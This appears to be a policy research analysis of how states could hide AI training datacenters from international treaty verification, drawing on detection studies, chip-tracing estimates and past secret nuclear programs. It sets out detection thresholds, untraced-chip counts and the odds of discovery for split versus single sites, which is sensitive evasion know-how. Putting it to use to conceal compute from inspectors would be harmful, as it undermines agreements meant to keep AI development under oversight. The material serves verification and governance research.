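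| Contractor, only for a defence ministry | Unclear, probably exempt | Covered unless a federal contract conflicts | Covered | Exempt |
| Large company, for the army and the public | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, only for internal use | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Company with revenue below $500 million, for the public | Covered | Covered, no fines | Covered, no fines | Covered |
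| Private university, for research | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Individual, as a hobby | Unclear | Covered, no fines | Covered, no fines | Exempt unless offered to the public |
| Collective with no legal form | Unclear | Unclear | Covered, no fines | Unclear |

### Are the exemptions justified?

The legal case for exempting states is strongest in Europe, where the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. *Recital 24* adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The practical case is that a published report on a military model could reveal the model's capabilities to an adversary, while a consumer regulator may have no staff cleared to read a secret one.

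Critics mostly accept that some secrecy is necessary but object to how broad the exemptions are. While governments were still negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, ECNL (2023), a European civil society group, argued that human rights treaties allow restrictions for national security only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. A blanket exemption does not apply that test. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the exemption in the final text a blanket one, although the text still requires states to act in line with international law.

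The need for secrecy justifies narrower exemptions for government agencies than current rules provide. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let companies redact sensitive details and submit some risk assessments confidentially. A government could similarly require its own agencies to report large training runs to a body with security clearance, without publishing anything. Exempting agencies matters little as long as companies carry out most of the largest runs, but it would matter more if governments began to train leading models.

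Small developers are exempt because a reporting duty that a large company hardly notices could take up much of a small team's time. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledged in the same act that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need further laws.

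## How large an AI datacenter could a state hide?

Governments exempt most of their own AI work from domestic rules, so a state would mainly be hiding a training run from foreign intelligence services and, under a treaty, from inspectors. Published estimates suggest that a state could probably conceal 5,000 AI chips in one place, and nobody can rule out an undeclared site with 10 or 20 times as many. The world's supply of untraced chips limits how many a state could hide across all its sites.

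### What gives a datacenter away

A datacenter turns almost all its electricity into heat, and much of its cooling equipment stands outside the building. Epoch AI's analysts use that equipment to measure datacenters from satellite images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they identify the type of cooling, count the units and the fans on each one, and estimate power use from these details. They then use the power estimate to estimate computing capacity and cost. For a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts, about 199,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $9 billion, based on images, regulatory filings and data on chip supply.

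Other signals come from the power grid, the building work, the staff and the suppliers. An AI datacenter draws a high, steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Satellites can photograph construction, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on what companies publish. Builders, technicians and engineers learn something about the site. Even small chip purchases leave contracts and trade records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought.

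A foreign government can't observe all of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods partly by the access they require. Satellites can observe a state without its permission. Aircraft and drones need access to its airspace, and power monitoring needs help from its electricity companies. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the chips exchange gradients over the site's internal network, but a run split across several sites would send some data over outside connections, where others might notice it. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

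### How the signals fade with size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Operators remove that much heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd from above.

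Datacenters with 1,000 H100-equivalents more often use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or the ground. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A datacenter with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have the same kind of outdoor cooling units.

Smaller datacenters are also harder to identify by their power use. An electricity company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide draw more than that, and its authors think the count is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The estimate for datacenters drawing more than 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about that much power.

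The table sets these signals beside the amount of training that each site could do in a year at 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Who else has similar equipment or power use | Training in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other datacenters, heavy industry, large campuses | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
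| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities built without deliberate concealment are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. Yet within a year, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the EU's threshold, and even 100 chips could exceed the treaty limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Satellite searches alone would therefore not be enough to enforce a strict agreement, even against a state that didn't try to hide its buildings.

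### How firm the 10,000-chip figure is

The figure rests largely on one piece of open research, a software classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize datacenters in satellite images. It found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in Clymer's sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

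Four sites are too few to show where detection fails. Software that recognized half of all small datacenters would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest missed site was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show detection is possible at 10 megawatts but can't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may have better, undisclosed methods, and a more determined effort with ordinary methods might also find smaller sites.

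A government that searches a whole country for datacenters also has to check false alarms. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million would produce a thousand false alarms. Many of the real datacenters it found would have no AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of datacenter power use. Inspectors could plausibly visit several hundred large sites, but hardly tens of thousands of small ones.

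Better chips will also weaken satellite detection, because the visible signals depend on heat and power, not directly on computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years with new chips. Epoch AI's projections for the Omaha site imply a similar change, from about 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts now to 23,000 in late 2028. States that can't buy the newest chips would gain less.

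### Hiding a site on purpose

If a state tries to conceal a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect that one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. This is a cautious statement about what other states could exclude, not a prediction that concealment would succeed, and no experiment supports it. Their paper lists the scarcity of research on active concealment among its limitations.

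Scher and Thiergart are more confident about a smaller site. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the amount used by 5,500 American homes. Around 500 datacenters worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity when they wrote, so the cluster would fit in many existing facilities. Some newer AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from the cooling at an ordinary datacenter, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state could disguise the difference.

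A site of this size is already useful. Its 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and about 6 × 10^25 in a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. A state with 100,000 chips could reach 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, a little over half the estimate for Grok 4.

Cost may discourage a state from the bigger project more than the physical signals do. At Epoch AI's estimated price per unit of capacity for Omaha, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $450 million and 100,000 about $4.5 billion. A large state could fit $450 million into a secret budget fairly easily, but $4.5 billion would be harder to account for. Any supplier would also notice an order for that many chips.

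Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could in principle train a large model on the seabed, but that sites on land would be much easier to build and maintain in secret.

### Insiders, suppliers and intelligence services

People might expose a site that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could give separate evidence that a state is following an agreement. Three rely on people and could help find hidden datacenters: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. These three need less preparation than monitoring devices on chips, many of which don't exist yet. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

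*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal post about AI companies that might automate their research in secret, lists common objections to such secrecy, including that employees might talk and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. The risk of a leak grows with the number of employees who know. These objections also apply to a state's program.

The risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about a site. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in any one year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that the secret lasts the year is 0.999^n, which is about 90 percent for 100 people and 37 percent for 1,000. Over two years, the chance for 1,000 people falls to 14 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and real people don't act independently, since one arrest or defection can change what the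 others do. But a project that needs ten times as many people is still much riskier.

Suppliers add to the risk of discovery. Chip companies know their large customers, and makers of cooling equipment and transformers keep records of their orders. Foreign agencies can approach any of these companies without entering the state that is hiding the site.

However, Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but third parties have trouble checking the agencies' reports. A government can also choose its staff for loyalty and punish anyone who talks, which is why Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Foreign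 agencies and insiders have exposed secret nuclear sites in the past, though some of those sites had operated for years before they were exposed.

There is therefore much stronger reason to expect exposure of a new site with 100,000 chips than of 5,000 chips in an existing building. The large site needs billions of dollars, a lot of visible equipment and many more people, and a mistake with any of these could reveal it. Most evidence of the small site would have to come from a few insiders or from the chip purchase.

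Exposure might not end the project, either. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how other states would respond to detection. An accused government can deny the accusation or refuse inspectors entry, and its accusers may not want to publish evidence that would reveal their sources.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

An inspector could also start from the number of chips in the world and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data, which now cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remainder to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave on the order of a million chips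 untraced.

They present that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It also limits the total across all hidden clusters, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the chips are. Splitting the program across sites therefore adds no chips, and it wastes some of their computing power. A limit on the size of each site wouldn't cap the total. If inspectors could find every site above 10,000 chips, a state could still run 20 sites of 5,000 and have 100,000 chips in all.

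This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors focus more on chips than on datacenters. They also point out that an agreement would regulate what AI chips do, and that requiring states to open every medium-sized datacenter would expose classified government systems, many of them unrelated to AI. Chip production is also easier to watch, since fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory for AI chips and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor datacenter construction, because each method can catch what the other misses.

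The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, is more optimistic about tracing chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the group's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The group argues that most chips are in datacenters too large to hide, and that customer records from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and other companies would let the two governments trace the rest. It estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, or 3 million if the world had ten times as many chips when the agreement began.

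| Estimate | Chips left untraced, out of 20.2 million | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| AI Futures Project, applied to the same total | About 300,000 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last column counts each chip as one H100 and assumes 40 percent utilization with all the chips in one place. By either estimate, the missing chips could train a model larger than Grok 4, but a hidden program would have at most about a twentieth of the world's compute. That small share would reassure a government that worries about a rival overtaking it, but not one that fears any single dangerous model. The largest hidden program would probably be smaller, because one state would have to collect the missing chips from many owners in many countries.

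The limit also has weaknesses. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites Epoch AI has located hold only about 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites. Sales records can also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, so the recorded buyer of a chip may no longer have it. The count also excludes consumer graphics chips, some of which can train models.

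A state that makes AI chips at home is harder to monitor, because it controls the production records that foreign inspectors would need. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government enforces the rules properly within its borders, and don't examine how the United States and China would verify this.

How much a state could hide also depends on when it starts. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, none could reach hidden sites, and inspectors would only need to find chips made before it began. The hidden stock would shrink as chips broke down, although better training methods would let the remaining ones produce more capable models. A state planning to cheat would therefore have a strong reason to set chips aside before the agreement took effect.

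## What do secret nuclear sites show about hiding AI datacenters?

Governments have searched for secret nuclear sites for decades, and the results give some idea of how long a state can hide a large technical project. In the best-known cases, intelligence agencies and insiders found most of the sites, sometimes only after many years, and routine inspections found few. A secret datacenter would be harder to recognize than a secret nuclear plant and would leave less evidence, but its owner would have fewer sources for the equipment.

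### Five secret programs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from having them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those other members' nuclear material, because material for power stations can also be used toward making a bomb. Countries usually get the material for a bomb by enriching uranium, which raises the share of its most fissile form, or by making plutonium in a reactor.

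Iraq began a secret enrichment program in the early 1980s. The Congressional Research Service (2017) says it remained "virtually undetected" by the IAEA's annual inspections. According to *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), major parts of the program were far from any declared site, and other work took place at declared sites in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, an engineer defected and revealed a large set of calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that had enriched uranium for the first American bomb. Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had discounted this method as slow and inefficient. The UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers, and they destroyed or removed the equipment. Iraq still did not tell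 the IAEA about its 1990 plan for a crash program until August 1995, after the general who had overseen its weapons work defected.

Iran started building an enrichment plant near Natanz in 2001, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programs. An exiled opposition group announced the site's existence in August 2002. Mark Hibbs reported that satellite images and purchasing records had led American analysts to suspect the site's purpose about a year before the announcement (quoted in the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2006). He also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates weeks before the announcement (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). In February 2003, Iran acknowledged the plant and let inspectors in, but it kept the plant and later expanded it.

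Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but didn't know what it was until they saw photographs from inside it in 2007. Israel bombed it that September. Syria cleared the ruins, put up another building and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

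Iran built its second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain, but Western intelligence agencies discovered it during construction. Iran declared the plant in September 2009, days before Western leaders announced it. According to a press report that Baker cites, Iran declared it only after learning that the agencies knew about it. Inspectors visited a month later, and the plant began enriching uranium in 2011.

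North Korea revealed one of its enrichment plants itself. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a finished hall at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. It said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries use to enrich uranium. In 2018 independent analysts publicly identified a suspected second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. American intelligence had reportedly known of it for about a decade. Neither revelation led to an inspection, and North Korea still enriches uranium.

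Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it relied on powers it gained after the country's military defeat. Its ordinary procedures were not the main reason for any of the four investigations.

If 5,000 people knew about Iraq's secret nuclear program and each had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it each year, it would almost certainly have been exposed within a year. For even odds of staying secret for nine years, each person's yearly chance of exposing it would have to be about 0.0015 percent. Iraq was a brutal police state, and many workers probably understood only their own part, so a freer country couldn't count on such silence. The mistake analysts made about Iraq is more directly relevant to distributed training. They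 dismissed a method because it was inefficient, but a state with enough money and a strong motive may accept inefficiency. Analysts who look only for efficient datacenters could make the same mistake.

### Cases nobody has found

These five programs can't show how often concealment succeeds, because the sample leaves out any site that is still secret. This also makes the typical time to discovery look too short, since the sites that stay hidden longest are the least likely to be counted. Dating discovery by public disclosure has the opposite effect, because intelligence agencies knew about Natanz, Fordow and probably Kangson before the public did.

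Secret AI training sites may be harder to discover than secret nuclear sites. A state with a new bomb often tests it, which sensors can detect, or announces it to deter enemies. But a state could train a model and use it for years without outsiders learning where it was trained. The fact that no secret training site is known is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Nuclear detection might also get harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technologies that help states hide nuclear work and technologies that help others find it. Secret programs become more likely if AI speeds up the hiding technologies more than the detection technologies. Although these are scenarios rather than forecasts, they are a reason not to assume that even nuclear sites will keep being discovered at the past rate.

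### Uranium, chips and models

Nuclear work contaminates its surroundings. Enrichment scatters tiny uranium particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces and whose composition shows that the uranium was processed. At Al Kibar, inspectors found processed uranium after Syria had demolished the building. Chips leave no equivalent residue, so if a state removes the servers from a room, inspectors may find heavy wiring and cooling equipment but nothing that proves what the servers computed.

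A secret enrichment plant is also suspicious in itself because, as Baker points out, states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one. Datacenters serve banks, hospitals, phone companies and governments, and armed forces keep some of theirs secret for legitimate reasons. So an inspector who finds an undeclared datacenter still has to show that it holds AI chips and that someone used them for a forbidden training run. On the other hand, a datacenter with a few thousand AI chips uses more electricity than a small centrifuge plant.

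The AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Many countries have uranium, and Iran and Libya bought centrifuge technology from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. No comparable network could set up a secret factory for advanced AI chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory is too large and complex to hide, and expect it to remain so for some years. A state that doesn't make its own chips must get finished ones from a handful of producers, through smugglers if necessary. But controlling the supply of new chips doesn't help inspectors with those already in circulation.

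States can move both nuclear equipment and AI servers. Iraq took its calutrons apart and drove them around on lorries, and inspectors caught it partly because the machines were huge. The 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day run at the EU's threshold would fill 400 of the usual eight-chip servers, which would fit in a few lorries. The state would lose training time and need another building with enough power, but the move could still be worthwhile if inspectors were on their way.

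Chips also become outdated, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for as long as a state keeps it. At the current rate of improvement, new chips in five years will do about ten times as much work per unit of electricity as today's. A state with a secret stock of chips therefore has a reason to use them soon. Market prices are a less reliable guide to how quickly chips become outdated, since H100 rents rose during much of 2026.

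The biggest difference between a secret nuclear site and a hidden AI datacenter may be what each produces. In Iraq, inspectors could count the uranium, remove it and check that none was missing. A trained model is a file, and one with 70 billion parameters fits on an ordinary portable drive, so nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Running the model for many users still takes chips, so hardware controls would continue to matter after training.

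Finally, inspectors have much less time. The table gives approximate periods, since the starting dates of several projects are uncertain.

| Site or program | From start of work to public exposure | From exposure to first international inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | 9 years | Weeks, after defeat in war |
| Natanz | 1 to 2 years | 6 months |
| Al Kibar | 6 years | 9 months after the bombing |
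| Fordow | 2 to 3 years | 1 month |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall | 1.5 years | None so far |
| Kangson | 15 years | None so far |

In four of these six cases, a 90-day training run that began on the day of exposure would have ended before any inspector arrived. An enrichment plant takes years to build and then has to keep running, so even a late discovery can leave time to stop a bomb. But a state that already had the chips and a suitable building could finish training a model before diplomats agreed on an inspection date.

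### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked that states weren't diverting material from declared facilities. It could request special inspections elsewhere, but in practice did so only when it already had credible evidence of a violation. Iraq's program showed how little this approach revealed about undeclared sites. The agency and its members spent several years developing a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, which they adopted in May 1997.

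Under the Protocol, a state declares much more than its nuclear material. Baker lists uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, other buildings on nuclear sites, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit most of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the samples don't settle the matter, they can look around and measure radiation. A state that says it can't give access to a particular place must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions another way.

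The Protocol is voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that 138 states had put it into practice by December 2021 and that enforcement is up to governments. The Protocol's record is good but short. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Protocol applied, so few states have tested it. Iran, which applied the Protocol for some years, is the main exception. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared locations there, at least some of them after tips from other states.

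### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly an inspection system can stop working. The IAEA has had no access to the country's most important nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. In September 2026, its inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

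On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to Iran's damaged nuclear sites until the war that began in February 2026 has ended permanently and Iran's conditions are met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). Iran maintains that it is fulfilling its obligations. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had seen no sign of repair work. But the agency doesn't know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

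Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the new facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. The article notes that this is a failure of verification and doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything.

Seventeen months without access would be long enough for five consecutive 90-day training runs. The attacks may also make other governments less willing to disclose where their datacenters are. Baker argued in 2023 that states could accept such disclosure because nearly all of them had disclosed their nuclear facilities. Since then, facilities that Iran had declared have been bombed, and its deputy foreign minister has suggested that the IAEA wants to return to assess how well American weapons worked. A state that regards its AI datacenters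 as military assets might likewise conclude that a public register would help an attacker.

### An equivalent for AI

An AI version of the Protocol would have to start with chips, because they are the part of the process inspectors can count. States would declare chips from manufacture through resale to disposal, as well as the machines that make them. Inspectors would need access to undeclared buildings, since covering only registered datacenters would repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

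Inspectors would also need a substitute for uranium particles. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes unique chip identifiers and activity logs that inspectors could examine, and compares them with the numbered seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear containers. These would provide some record of a chip's past. However, an inspector has to find the chip first, and millions of chips already in use don't have the necessary features.

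Speed would matter more than in the nuclear system. The IAEA can report a state when it can't verify compliance, even without proof of a weapons program, but Baker notes that in practice it usually waits for clear evidence. An AI agreement could hardly wait that long, so it would have to treat a refused or delayed visit as a violation in itself, with consequences that governments had settled in advance. The inspectors would also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA does, and other states would have to trust those tips enough to act on them.

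Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify AI agreements if they first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. But his argument is about training that takes thousands of specialized chips, and it weakens as that number falls. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume a harder case, in which distributed training works with little loss and rules must therefore cover small datacenters too. They conclude that states can't verify rules on datacenter computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme relies on special hardware inside each datacenter, which a hidden site would not have.

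The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends the same path for AI. But governments may fix the weaknesses only after a scandal, as they did with Iraq, where the fix took six years, from 1991 to 1997. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year for six years, a model that takes 3,200 chips to train today would take four or five by the end.

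## Why would a state split a training run it could hide in one place?

A government that can keep inspectors waiting for months may have little reason to spread its chips across several sites. Distributed training would then matter mainly for companies, criminals and volunteers, who have to hide from a state that can search their buildings. This argument holds for most training runs a state might want to hide, but it is weaker for the largest ones.

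### The case for one site

A state can hide a datacenter in ways that nobody else can. It can close off land or take over an existing building. It can order the electricity company to keep quiet about a new customer. Its police can turn visitors away, and its courts can jail an engineer for revealing state secrets. These methods work as well for one large site as for 20 small ones, and one site takes fewer people to guard.

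A single site is also better for training a model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories and another Chinese network research institute, report that developers of large models prefer to have all their chips in one machine room. If they can't, they try to move the servers to a nearby one, and they keep to three datacenters or fewer to limit complexity. A secret project would have the same technical reasons to use one site, and every extra site would need staff who might reveal the project.

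Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, applied the argument to China in a podcast interview in October 2024. He thought outsiders probably wouldn't notice a gigawatt datacenter there, because the country builds so many factories and power plants. He said one Chinese aluminum mill uses more than 5 gigawatts, and doubted anyone abroad could tell if it switched from making aluminum to training AI. China could build other mills to replace the lost metal. He also said American companies were planning to link datacenters because they struggled to get enough power in one place, a problem China doesn't have.

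Patel made these remarks spontaneously and offered no test of them. Servers would need cooling equipment that an aluminum mill lacks, and satellite images might show it. His example is also far larger than necessary. He estimates that an H100 uses 1,200 to 1,400 watts in total, so 5 gigawatts would supply nearly four million of them, several times the roughly one million chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 120 megawatts, or 2 percent of the mill's power, so his argument is more convincing for a realistic cluster than for the one he described. His interviewer concluded that if China can hide the power use, other countries can control its AI only through chips.

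### The case for 20 sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If distributed training didn't work, inspectors would only have to look for datacenters of that size, which they could probably detect. With distributed training, a state could instead use 20 datacenters of 5,000 chips, each drawing only about 6 megawatts. Without an agreement, Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep doing large runs in a few large datacenters. But if an agreement banned such runs, they think a cheating state might well spread out its chips.

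They suggest that a 20-way split might cost 30 percent more than a single site, which a state could easily afford. At the Omaha site's price, the split would add about $1.4 billion to a cost of $4.5 billion. The 30 percent is illustrative, and other evidence supports both higher and lower figures. If the losses that Epoch AI reports for eight copies of a model kept growing at the same rate, 20 copies would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one.

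Faster connections reduce the extra cost. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP would cost three times as much as a colocated one over 100-megabit connections, but his figures imply only about 1.3 times as much over gigabit connections. With links as fast as Google's, the copies of the model can stay synchronized at every step. Scher and Thiergart quote Google's report that it trained its Gemini model this way across several datacenters. A state with its own fiber network could therefore plausibly keep the extra cost near 30 percent, although nobody outside the large companies knows the real figure. Patel told an interviewer that whether the loss was 20 percent or 50 percent was a company secret.

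Splitting might also help a project survive after someone finds part of it. Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry and joined Patel in the interview, argued that a huge central facility attracts attention and gives saboteurs an obvious target for a computer worm. Patel was doubtful, because operators can cut a training cluster off from outside networks. Operators can't isolate a run at several sites as completely, because the sites have to exchange data. The case for splitting is stronger against physical attack, since a government might reasonably prefer 20 targets to one after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

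Finally, a state's chips may already be in many places. In 2024 Patel mentioned rumors that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu were dividing up Huawei's 910B chips, of which he counted about 600,000. Linking the companies' existing datacenters would avoid most of the transport, construction and staff needed to collect the chips in one new building. But linking them only helps a covert project if the chips are undeclared or if inspectors don't check how their owners use them.

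### Comparing the chances of discovery

Suppose a project has n sites, and investigators have an independent chance q of finding each one during the run. The chance that all stay hidden is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If investigators have a 50 percent chance of finding a single large site, 20 small ones are safer only if the chance of finding each is below 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or about 3.4 percent.

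The table gives this break-even point for other levels of risk. The last column assumes the state covers the 30 percent penalty by adding chips, so it needs 26 sites of 5,000 chips instead of 20.

| Chance of discovery for one large site | Break-even chance for each of 20 sites | Break-even chance for each of 26 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 percent |
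| 90 percent | 10.9 percent | 8.5 percent |

At the middle level, a small site has to be about 15 times less likely to attract notice than the large one for splitting to help. It might be if other governments search mainly by satellite, because a 6-megawatt datacenter resembles thousands of ordinary buildings, while few buildings use 120 megawatts. Splitting works less well against a rival with good informers, because the risk of leaks depends on how many people know about the project in total, and splitting usually increases that number. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the project in a year, 20 sites with 35 people each would reach a 50 percent risk from leaks alone.

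Rahman points out that the risk of detection accumulates as a run goes on, but a faster run needs more hardware and more sites. If every site faces the same risk in each 90-day period, five sites that run for 360 days are as risky as 20 that run for 90. In practice, fewer sites would probably be safer, because much of the risk comes from buying equipment and setting up, which happens once per site.

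All these comparisons count the discovery of any site as failure. A state that fears sanctions or the collapse of a treaty would agree, but one that mainly wants a finished model might not. Suppose each of 20 sites has a 30 percent chance of being discovered and has to shut down if it is. Other governments are then almost certain to learn of the project, but there is a 98 percent chance that at least half the sites keep working to the end. Because each site holds its own copy of the model, the remaining ones can continue training more slowly. With one large site, the state could lose all its hardware at once, but only if other governments destroyed it or forced the state to give it up, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. Even then, the state could save the training already done by keeping a copy of the unfinished model elsewhere.

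### Shared staff and suppliers

The 98 percent figure doesn't account for the possibility that finding one site helps investigators find others. Sites in the same project may get their chips and cooling equipment from the same suppliers. They also share repair specialists, a team that runs the training software, and a source of funding. An investigator who obtains a supplier's order book or questions a repair specialist could learn about many sites at once.

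Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shared supplier exposes all 20 sites, and that each site also has its own 1 percent chance of discovery. The shared supplier raises the chance that investigators find at least one site from 18 percent to 26 percent. The chance that the state loses every site rises proportionally much more, from practically zero to about 10 percent.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that inspecting one site may also reveal the whole operation, because inspectors may find evidence that links it to the others. If every discovery led to all the other sites, an investigation could start at any of the 20 sites, and the project would be no more likely to survive it than a single datacenter would. In the example with a 30 percent risk per site, the state would almost certainly lose every site.

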